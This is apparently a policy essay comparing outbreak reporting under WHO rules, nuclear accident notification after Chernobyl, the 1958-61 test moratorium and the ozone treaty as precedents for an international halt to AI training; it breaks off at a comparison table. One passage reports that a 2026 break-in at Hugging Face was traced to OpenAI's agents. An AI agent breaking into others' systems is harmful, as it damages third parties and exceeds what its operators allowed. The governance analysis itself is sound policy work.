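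Reporting fell after the Saudi rule and rose after the vaccine scheme. Each year between 1989 and 1995, about 5 per cent more of the 54 countries stopped reporting any cases than before the rule, which would amount to some 19 countries over seven years. Under the vaccine scheme, the trend in reporting turned upwards by about 6 per cent of countries a year. Reports of measles, which neither change affected, showed no such breaks. The drop was largest outside the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. A country with only a few past cases could stop reporting without arousing suspicion, but nobody would have believed a country inside the belt that suddenly claimed to have no meningitis.

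Measured against measles, the fall after the Saudi rule shrinks to 3.4 per cent a year and is only weakly significant, while the rise after the vaccine scheme holds up. WHO also standardised its reporting method when the scheme started, which probably explains some of the rise. A government that reports no cases may have had none, although Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that real falls in disease would also have shown up in the worst-affected countries.

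Repeated dealings may help, as they did for the rival AI firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) finds in a theoretical model that a country is more willing to report truthfully if the game is repeated indefinitely than if it is played once.

### Travel bans against WHO's advice

When WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, it recommended against any general ban on travel or trade with the affected countries. Rhymer and Speare (2017), in WHO's *Bulletin*, compared this advice with the travel rules that governments published during the epidemic and found that close to 60 countries, about three in ten, had gone beyond it. A panel that reviewed the response in 2015 at WHO's request put the share at nearly a quarter of WHO's members. On either count, several dozen governments ignored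 a recommendation that they had helped give WHO the power to issue. Worsnop, in *Provoking Barriers* (2017), argues that the declaration itself prompted many of these measures, although WHO had issued it partly to prevent them.

In 2026 the restrictions followed even sooner. The day after Tedros's declaration, the United States announced restrictions on visitors from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan (Scientific American, *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads*, 2026). The timing does not prove that the declaration caused them, since governments were also reacting to the outbreak. On 22 May WHO recommended against suspending flights or refusing entry (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). Uganda then had two confirmed cases, both infected in Congo, and had found no further transmission, while South Sudan had no confirmed cases. WHO reasoned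 that closures push people towards informal crossings, where nobody can monitor them (Business Today, *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda*, 2026).

Canada stopped admitting most visitors from the three countries for 90 days, and others, including Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, also imposed restrictions (Pulse Uganda, *List*, 2026). At the end of May, Tedros warned that such measures could discourage openness about cases (Tasamba, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). Uganda's health ministry also said in June that blanket bans "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly" (The Standard, *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions*).

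Uganda was less open to the argument when it concerned Congo. On 21 May its government suspended flights and public transport between the two countries, according to Zawya's *Ebola outbreak stirs fears of Covid-style trade curbs in East Africa* (2026). Lorries carrying fish and vegetables waited for days on the Congolese side of the Bwera crossing, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) describes. Uganda, itself subject to travel restrictions from richer countries, had imposed its own on a poorer neighbour.

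Uganda has found no new Ebola cases since 16 July, and WHO's Emergency Committee commended it for this in August (*Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). On 11 October the United States nevertheless extended its travel notice on Uganda by 30 days, because infected people might still arrive overland from Congo. The notice left out Kenya, which had just confirmed its first case (Sekyi, *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan*, 2026). The American concern about the Congolese border was reasonable, since transmission in Congo was still heavy. But a government that sees this learns that restrictions depend mostly on its neighbours, and that reporting promptly will not end them.

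States have continued to report outbreaks. Kenya notified WHO on 6 October, the day after its patient died, according to Radio Generation's *WHO warns countries against travel, trade bans over Ebola cases* (2026), and Nigeria has also reported cases. But a patient in a Nairobi hospital is hard to hide, so these reports are weak evidence of how governments handle small, remote outbreaks. A late report is also not always a cover-up. The Congolese outbreak was probably larger than the authorities knew when they announced it on 15 May, and the GeneXpert, a widely used testing machine, cannot detect the strain.

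### Disputes over when there is an emergency

Critics have accused WHO of declaring emergencies too readily in some cases and too slowly in others. It declared one over a new influenza virus on 25 April 2009, when only a few countries had cases, and called it a pandemic in June. Governments ordered large amounts of vaccine, and many could not use it all. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, and journalists at the *British Medical Journal* found that some of WHO's advisers had taken money from drug companies. In 2011 an independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret. The death toll supports both sides. Simonsen and colleagues, in a study for WHO (2013), estimated that the virus killed about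 as many people as ordinary seasonal influenza, but that far more of them were under 65.

Five years later WHO faced the opposite criticism, that it had acted too late. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. In 2015 the Associated Press reported, based on internal WHO documents, that officials had considered a declaration in early June but feared that it would anger the governments concerned, hurt their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. So the penalty a country is expected to suffer can delay the international alert even after that country has reported its outbreak.

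The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly on whether to declare the new coronavirus in China an emergency. Members who opposed a declaration pointed to the small number of cases abroad, and several disliked having only two options, an emergency or nothing. A week later there were more than 80 cases in 18 other countries, and the committee supported a declaration. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier, but it also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration.

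Tedros has also gone against his advisers. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although committee members opposed the declaration by nine to six. In June 2025 the committee unanimously agreed that the emergency over a later mpox outbreak should continue, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025).

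In 2026, governments disagreed with WHO about how to respond to Ebola, but not seriously about whether it was an emergency. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Congo had confirmed 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and Tedros kept the emergency in force the next day.

These disputes make the health regime a better guide to AI than the oil regime, where everyone watches the same price. But they tend to end, because within weeks or months the cases and deaths show roughly how bad an outbreak is, and critics can say with some confidence that WHO acted too early or too late. An AI model that nobody has trained yet has no cases or deaths to count, although the AI incidents of 2026 give people some evidence to argue from.

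### Costs that others impose

The health regime most resembles a halt in that reporting harms the state that does it, and reporting is also where compliance is weakest. States hide nuclear accidents for similar reasons, though they may also be to blame for the accident.

The duty of other states to keep their borders open is a more discouraging precedent for a halt. Keeping a border open exposes a government to little more than some domestic criticism, and WHO asks for this restraint only while an emergency lasts. Dozens of governments refused it in 2014, 2021 and 2026. If states will not accept such a small restraint after WHO has publicly explained it, a voluntary agreement to give up something as valuable as a more capable AI model looks fragile.

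But the losses from reporting an outbreak and from halting AI training have different causes. Other governments impose most of the losses from reporting, and they could prevent them by following WHO's advice or outweigh them with help, as with the meningitis vaccine. In the invented example above, a country that faced no restrictions would gain 3 by reporting and would need no persuasion. A developer that halts gives up the product of its own work. Its rivals can reduce that loss by halting too, but the developer would still be without the model it wanted. Somebody could compensate the developer, though that raises other questions.

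Nobody profits from the spread of a virus, so a government that hides an outbreak is trying to avoid a loss. Its position usually gets worse as the disease spreads and discovery becomes more likely. A developer that hides a training run, by contrast, is trying to make a gain, and its position improves until the model is finished.

Animal farming is the nearest exception in public health, because farmers earn their living from animals that may carry disease. In November 2020 Denmark ordered the killing of all its farmed mink, about 15 million animals, after a mutated coronavirus had spread from them to people. The government had no legal authority to kill the healthy herds, and it later paid the industry billions of kroner. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* lists compensation for slaughtered livestock among the ways to get farmers to report disease, but warns that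 poorer countries may struggle to fund it. Denmark could order a modest industry within its own borders to stop. Frontier AI developers are much richer, and some answer to rival governments.

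## Chernobyl and the duty to report nuclear accidents

Radioactive dust crosses borders as a virus does, but foreign governments can detect it from their own territory without help from the country it came from. They learned of the Chernobyl accident this way in April 1986.

### From the explosion to a treaty

At 1.24 a.m. on Saturday 26 April, reactor 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of an emergency power supply. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On Monday morning, radiation monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,300 km away, went off as employees walked through. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent about 800 people away.

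The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how the authorities found the true source in about three hours. The institute heard from Forsmark at around 10 a.m. and soon learned that radiation had also risen elsewhere in Sweden, in Finland and in Denmark. At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters built to verify bans on nuclear tests. Its staff analysed the latest Stockholm filter, and the mix of radioactive substances on it could only have come from a reactor accident. Wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the staff had a list of five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

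Soviet officials told the Scandinavian governments for six hours that nothing was wrong, according to Time magazine. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement saying that an accident had damaged a reactor.

Contaminated air first reached Sweden on 27 April, so a warning on the day of the accident would have arrived before it. Farmers can use such a warning, because cows that eat contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk. Farmers kept their cows indoors where contamination of the grass exceeded the Swedish limit, and the iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the permitted level.

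The IAEA's members adopted the early notification convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

### What the convention requires

The duty to report applies when radioactive material escapes, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The treaty's list of covered facilities and activities, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, waste sites, shipments, radioactive sources for medicine, industry and research, and the isotope batteries that power some satellites.

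A state that has such an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected of what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, its radiation readings and its protective measures, and keep this information up to date. Unlike the health regulations, the convention sets no deadline in hours. In practice, the state itself judges whether a release is serious enough to report.

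The convention's list of accidents that states must report does not cover nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others of accidents outside the list. The convention gives no reason for the difference, but it is probably secrecy, because a full report on a weapons accident could help a rival work out where the weapons are and how they are built. The five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

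The IAEA must pass on any notice it receives at once to its members, the other parties and any other country that may be affected, and must supply the details to those who ask. Recipients may use this information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. The convention does not let the agency inspect the site, establish for itself that an accident has happened or penalise a state that fails to report one. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of this when it joins.

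### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network of laboratories in 22 countries, to ruthenium-106 in the air. This radioactive metal forms in reactor fuel, and nobody had detected it in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. Laboratories in Austria, Norway and the Czech Republic reported it the same day.

The highest reading, in Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or about one atom decaying every six seconds in each cubic metre. That level is harmless, but the cloud covered most of Europe, so the release must have been large. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,100 air measurements and estimates the release at about 250 terabecquerels. That is almost 500 times the ruthenium-106 that escaped in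 a 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7, a Siberian plant. Even a commission convened by a Russian institute estimated about 100 terabecquerels. AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reports that, according to French experts, a release of 100 to 300 terabecquerels in France would have led to measures to protect people nearby.

The IAEA asked 43 countries on 7 October for their measurements and for any known source. None declared one. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that belongs to Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, and reprocesses spent fuel. Russian officials and institutions denied that it was responsible and offered other accounts, which do not fit the measurements well:

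| Russian account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only one Russian station, in St Petersburg, found traces | Russia's own weather service, Roshydromet, later reported 76.1 and 52.3 millibecquerels per cubic metre at two places near Mayak, 986 and 440 times the previous month's levels |
| The ruthenium may have come from Romania, where readings were highest | The cloud was already about as wide as Romania (some 600 km) when it arrived, so it had travelled a long way |
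| A satellite with a ruthenium battery burned up | Mountain stations measured less than stations below them, and space organisations reported no missing satellite |
| The soil around Mayak contains no ruthenium | Other Russian measurements found some within 20 km, though a French group found a raised level in only one of eight samples |

The IAEA's compiled data contained only two Russian reports, one of minimal traces and one of no traces, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Roshydromet said it had published its higher readings on its own websites on 13 October and had hidden nothing.

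Masson and colleagues traced the air that reached the Romanian station with the highest reading back to the area around Mayak on 25 and 26 September. The cloud contained almost nothing but ruthenium, which rules out a reactor accident and suggests reprocessing. They called Mayak only a possible source, partly because the soil there held less ruthenium than expected after a major release. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) then compared the ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna with that in various fuels. The ruthenium on the filter matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, which Mayak routinely reprocesses, and the paper concluded that Mayak was the most likely source. This result rests on a single contaminated filter, but it agrees with the wind data, and nobody has proposed another site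 that fits both.

Scientists from Russia and other European countries met twice in 2018 to investigate the release but could not agree on its source. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, asked whether experts could take measurements on site and received no positive answer. The IAEA said it could not tell where the release had happened "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release".

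If Mayak was the source, Russia may still not have broken the convention, because the levels abroad were never dangerous. But the duty applies as soon as a release *may* cross a border and *could* matter to safety there. Operators who had just accidentally released 250 terabecquerels could hardly have known how much the cloud would thin out before it reached other countries.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

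On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian navy test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed two servicemen and five Rosatom employees. Military officials first described the device as an ordinary liquid-fuelled rocket engine. Two days later Rosatom said the accident had involved "isotope power sources". DFRLab's *Possible Nuclear Catastrophe in Russia Under Tight Kremlin Control* (2019) reports that on 13 August the authorities acknowledged that gamma radiation had briefly risen to between four and sixteen times normal at six of eight monitoring points in Severodvinsk, a city 30 km away.

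AP's *Russian agency reveals details of radiation after explosion* reports that on 26 August Roshydromet attributed the rise in radiation to a cloud of gases containing isotopes of barium, strontium and lanthanum. Meduza's *New Russian government data on August 8 explosion* (2019) concluded from this that a nuclear reactor had definitely been involved.

Four stations in the global network that monitors for nuclear tests recorded the event. Two days after the explosion, some of the network's Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data. By 13 August only two of the seven were still transmitting (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). Russia blamed "communication and network issues", and a deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary. Two more stations resumed by 20 August. The timing is suspicious because the isotopes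 in the air could have shown what kind of weapon Russia was testing, but nobody has proved that Russia switched the stations off.

When the IAEA asked about the accident, Russia's emergencies ministry replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It also said that radiation in the region had returned to its natural level. The first argument is weak if the device contained a reactor, since the convention covers any reactor and makes no exception for military ones. It is better if the device ran on an isotope battery, because the convention mentions such batteries only in space objects. The second argument is stronger in either case, because the convention requires no notice of an accident that poses no danger abroad.

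### Why a state may stay silent

Sending a notice takes almost no money or effort, but the state that sends it admits that it had an accident and may face claims for compensation, bans on its food exports, anger at home or questions about a secret programme. In the invented outbreak example, a government did better by reporting only if the chance of discovery was above one half. For a radioactive release, discovery requires other countries both to detect the release and to show where it came from. Suppose they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it and, if they do, a 40 per cent chance of proving its origin. The overall chance of discovery is then 38 per cent, and silence is the better choice if the consequences are the same as in the outbreak example. If the chance of proof rises to 80 per cent, the overall chance is 76 per cent and the government does better by reporting.

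The three cases fit this pattern. In 1986 the Swedes had evidence of both the release and its origin within hours, and the Soviet government stopped denying the accident the same day. In 2017 the release was detected immediately, but the evidence of its origin took years to assemble and remained circumstantial, and Russia has never accepted it. At Nyonoksa the most revealing measurements came from inside Russia, which could choose when to publish them.

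Three cases are weak evidence, and a country's failure to report an accident attracts more attention than routine compliance. Japan did tell the IAEA about the trouble at its Fukushima plant on the day of the 2011 tsunami, but it could hardly have hidden such a widely watched accident.

### Dangerous results inside a company

Instruments in other countries detected Chernobyl's radioactive cloud, but none would detect a dangerous AI training result. If a developer found in internal tests that its new model could break into well-protected computer networks without expert help, the model would still be just a file on the developer's own machines. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A duty to report would therefore depend on the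 company's honesty, or on employees willing to speak out.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that before releasing a frontier model, American developers should write a structured argument that it poses no threat to national security. Anything that later weakens a claim in this argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate the model and require developers to improve their safeguards, which is far more than the IAEA can do under the notification convention. The scheme covers only publicly released models, though Ortega notes that such arguments could in principle cover internal use.

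A report on a new capability may also help rivals learn that it is achievable and perhaps how to achieve it. Reports on nuclear weapons accidents can also help rivals, and the nuclear powers kept those reports voluntary. Confidential reports to a trusted body would reduce the problem if rival governments could agree on which body to trust.

Outsiders do notice some AI harms, as when the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in in July 2026 that OpenAI then traced to its own agents. Researchers can also test any model that a company releases, and inspectors might detect the training itself by checking chips and data centres. These possibilities make the contrast with radiation less sharp. But outsiders can learn what a model can do from a break-in only after somebody has trained and run it, which is too late for a halt meant to prevent that model. The victim of a cyberattack may also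 be unable to tell which model carried it out, much as European laboratories could measure the ruthenium but could not prove where it came from.

### Reporting and stopping

A state can comply fully with the notification convention and keep all its reactors running. The Soviet Union restarted the first of Chernobyl's three remaining reactors in the autumn of 1986, and Ukraine closed the last in December 2000, after years of negotiation with Western governments over money. The incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 likewise concerns what the two governments tell each other, and would leave both free to continue training AI.

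Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as evidence that a crisis can produce international rules that governments would not have accepted before. Governments quickly agreed to rules on reporting accidents, which required them to give up very little, but took much longer to agree to a rule about closing dangerous reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, says that states should plan to shut down a reactor if they cannot upgrade it to an adequate standard, but it allows them to consider their energy needs when choosing the date.

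## Two agreements that required costly restraint: nuclear tests and ozone

Governments have occasionally agreed to stop something that they or their companies wanted to continue. Two of these agreements resemble a halt in AI training more closely than an oil release or an accident report does. From 1958 to 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, although American and Soviet generals wanted to continue. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries cut and later ended their production of profitable chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases, the participating countries caused the danger through work they valued, and each could hope to gain by continuing while the others stopped.

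### Three promises and no treaty

The three nuclear powers held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). One American test in the Pacific in 1954 had the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT and exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout. Protests against testing spread around the world.

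American officials disagreed about whether to stop nuclear testing. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that testing would cost the country its allies. In March 1958 a panel of government scientists told President Eisenhower that by the end of the year the United States would be ahead in nearly every size of weapon, so a ban would preserve its lead.

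The Soviet Union announced at the end of that month that it was halting its tests. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, if the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped. To secure Britain's agreement, he agreed to share American information on weapon design. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, after all three countries had rushed through a last round of tests. A week later Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained that the Soviet Union was still testing, but the Soviet tests soon stopped.

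The moratorium consisted of separate promises, and each government could withdraw its own if another resumed testing. It left existing weapons in place, just as a halt to training would leave existing AI models in use. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that a suspension of testing would be significant only if it led to limits on the weapons themselves.

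### The dispute over underground tests

An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect. An underground explosion mainly shakes the ground, like a small earthquake. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how well they could detect each kind of test. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

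The underground estimate relied largely on a single American test, according to the *Record of Cabinet Meeting by Starbird* of December 1959. The United States set off several more bombs underground in October 1958, and the results suggested that the posts would mistake far more earthquakes for explosions than estimated. When American negotiators raised this in Geneva the following January, the Soviets called it a diversion and disputed the numbers. They were right about the numbers, because the US Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

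Critics of the moratorium also worked out that a state might cheat by testing bombs in large underground cavities, which greatly reduce how much an explosion shakes the ground. In theory, a 100-kiloton explosion could look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton bomb needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, which one State Department adviser thought almost impossible to dig. But the theory was sound, and Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

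In 1960 the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of about 20 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain size. The Soviet Union offered three inspections. If there were 100 such tremors a year, and inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test, a state that secretly held five tests would have a 68 per cent chance of discovery with 20 inspections and a 14 per cent chance with three. The chances would be lower if inspectors could miss a test, and Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in December 1959 that they had only a "very small" chance of success even at the right site.

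The moratorium also seriously hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout, Time reported. In the autumn of 1959, Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for underground tests because the country could not "afford to fall behind", according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. Eisenhower extended the American suspension to the end of that year and then let it lapse. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet government had already promised not to test unless Western countries did, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported in August.

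France had not promised to stop testing, and it exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, later complained to the United Nations that the United States and Britain had done nothing to stop France. The complaint was partly propaganda, but the Soviet Union had some reason to worry about tests by a member of the opposing alliance.

In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to agreeing on a ban on all but small underground tests, which would have been halted temporarily while scientists improved detection. Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. Two weeks beforehand, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

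### The Soviet resumption of 1961

President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, was reluctant to test. The CIA director told him that American intelligence would need luck to detect a small Soviet explosion. A panel of scientists saw no urgent need for American tests, but the military disagreed, as did the public by two to one in a July poll. By early August, during a crisis over West Berlin, Kennedy had ordered preparations for tests to begin no earlier than 1962.

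The Soviet Union was ready to resume testing sooner. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, it announced on 30 August that it would do so, which the American government had learned shortly beforehand through intelligence. The first test took place on 1 September. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The library gives its force as 58 megatons, while Burr and Montford give 50.

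The White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement of new nuclear tests "atomic blackmail". Two weeks later, when Kennedy resumed underground tests, the White House complained that the Soviet Union had acted without warning after a great deal of preparation. The United States had prepared much less. Kennedy wanted his first test to yield at least 100 kilotons, more than the first Soviet one, but the bomb that was ready on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons. American tests in the atmosphere resumed on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones, partly because Kennedy had first tried to reach an agreement.

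American and British experts concluded at the end of 1961 that the United States still had the overall advantage despite the Soviet Union's head start. They thought the Soviet Union would need two or three years to overtake it, even if the Americans held no atmospheric tests. The response window, the time a party has to discover another's advance and act on it, was therefore long.

This did not save the moratorium, because the Soviet government had other reasons to test. It had conducted far fewer tests than the United States, so a halt kept it at a disadvantage. A Soviet diplomat described the resumption as a reaction to Kennedy's military build-up, and the Berlin crisis made a show of strength attractive. Inspectors might have noticed the preparations, but they could not have prevented the tests. The only penalty was that the United States would also resume, and it was likely to do so anyway.

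### A ban on what outsiders could detect

On 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would check with its own instruments. Khrushchev rejected it within a week but accepted a very similar ban two years later. In between, the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons and came close to nuclear war over Cuba. They also failed again to agree on inspections for a complete ban. In early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and Kennedy would have settled for five, but the Soviets would accept only two or three.

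The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests without sending inspectors. Underground tests remained legal, which made the treaty much easier for its members to accept. The American military chiefs, who had wanted to test without limit, accepted it on condition that the government kept testing underground and improved its monitoring. The superpowers continued to develop weapons and mainly gave up tests that spread fallout, which harmed their own citizens too.

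More than 100 countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but France and China refused. France later held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China held 23. During the negotiations, Kennedy's envoy had raised the possibility of joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. So France and China faced little more than criticism. The treaty survived because their tests did not threaten the superpowers' lead, and neither superpower had to respond with atmospheric tests.

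### Why rivals seldom agree to limit arms

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspection because of what else inspectors learn. A visit that confirms a base holds no banned missiles, for example, also helps the visitors to attack the base. Without inspection, rivals can miss out on agreements that would benefit both, since building weapons often leaves them poorer with the same balance of power. The familiar explanation for why they don't agree to build fewer is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. That explanation is incomplete because a state can let inspectors in, and enough inspection would reveal any cheating at once.

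Their model can be simplified by ignoring the delay before rewards and penalties arrive. A state that secretly tries to build a weapon pays a cost k and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, its rival notices the attempt with probability m, which rises with the amount of inspection. S is the reward for keeping the agreement, which the state loses if its cheating comes to light, and G is what it gains from having the weapon. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

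(p + m(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k.

With invented values of p = 0.2, S = 5 and k = 1, a weapon worth 20 makes the right-hand side 3, so m has to be at least 0.5. If the weapon is worth 25, m has to be at least 0.75. Suppose that inspection strict enough to push m above 0.6 would reveal so much that the rival would rather use the information than keep the agreement. The two sides could then make a deal over the weapon worth 20 but not the one worth 25, even though a deal over either would leave both better off.

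Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see in the dockyards. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it would not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

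Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows the cases are important, but not how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented.

The test-ban talks also support the theory. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion was reasonable, because American officials did see inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The moratorium is harder to explain, since it held for almost three years without inspectors or reliable detection. In the model's terms, small underground tests may have offered too little gain to justify the risk of exposure.

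### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Because the reactions release the chlorine again, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

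CFC manufacturers fought regulation for a decade, according to a comparison of past crises in the AI policy newsletter The Option Space. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Molina and Rowland's theory had not predicted this, and some scientists blamed air currents or the solar cycle instead. When two dozen governments signed the protocol in September 1987, research aircraft were still measuring the chlorine over Antarctica. The results, which strongly implicated CFCs, came out two weeks later.

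Governments could sign before the science was settled partly because the first step was moderate. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s and to review the targets as evidence accumulated. In 1990 the members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, but in early March 1988 its chairman was still telling American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The Option Space attributes the company's support for regulation to the profitable substitutes it had already developed. The order of events suggests that the treaty also helped make the substitutes profitable, because few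 customers would have paid more for them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. DuPont could also afford to switch, as CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales.

### Trade limits, payments and cheap substitutes

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them and to refuse some of their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions were the key to the treaty's success. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises his argument as the claim that environmental treaties work when their own terms make it worthwhile to join and comply.

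Suppose, for example, that complying costs a country 3 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for each member. A country that expects four others to join stays out, because it would lose only 2 in trade. If it expects eight others to join, it would lose 4 by staying out, so it joins. Once there are more than six members, every outsider wants to join and no member wants to leave. To address the risk that too few countries would join, the protocol took effect only after at least 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

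Members also had reason to carry out the threat, because the limits stopped production from moving abroad and protected their own manufacturers from cheaper imports.

The rival explanation is that complying was cheap enough to need little enforcement. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, came to more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. On these figures, the country was better off acting whatever others did, like the oil importers in the payoff example. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler similarly concluded in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s matched what each would have chosen without a treaty.

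Both explanations are probably right, but for different countries. The cost estimates explain why rich countries led. They are less convincing for China and India, which wanted cheap refrigeration for growing populations and had more urgent health problems. Neither signed in 1987. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests the money mattered, though both countries also faced the trade limits by then. It is hard to measure what the trade limits achieved on their own, because every country has now joined and there are no outsiders left to compare with the members. The world has phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

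### How a halt to AI training differs

| | Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Test ban, 1963 | Montreal Protocol | Halt to AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
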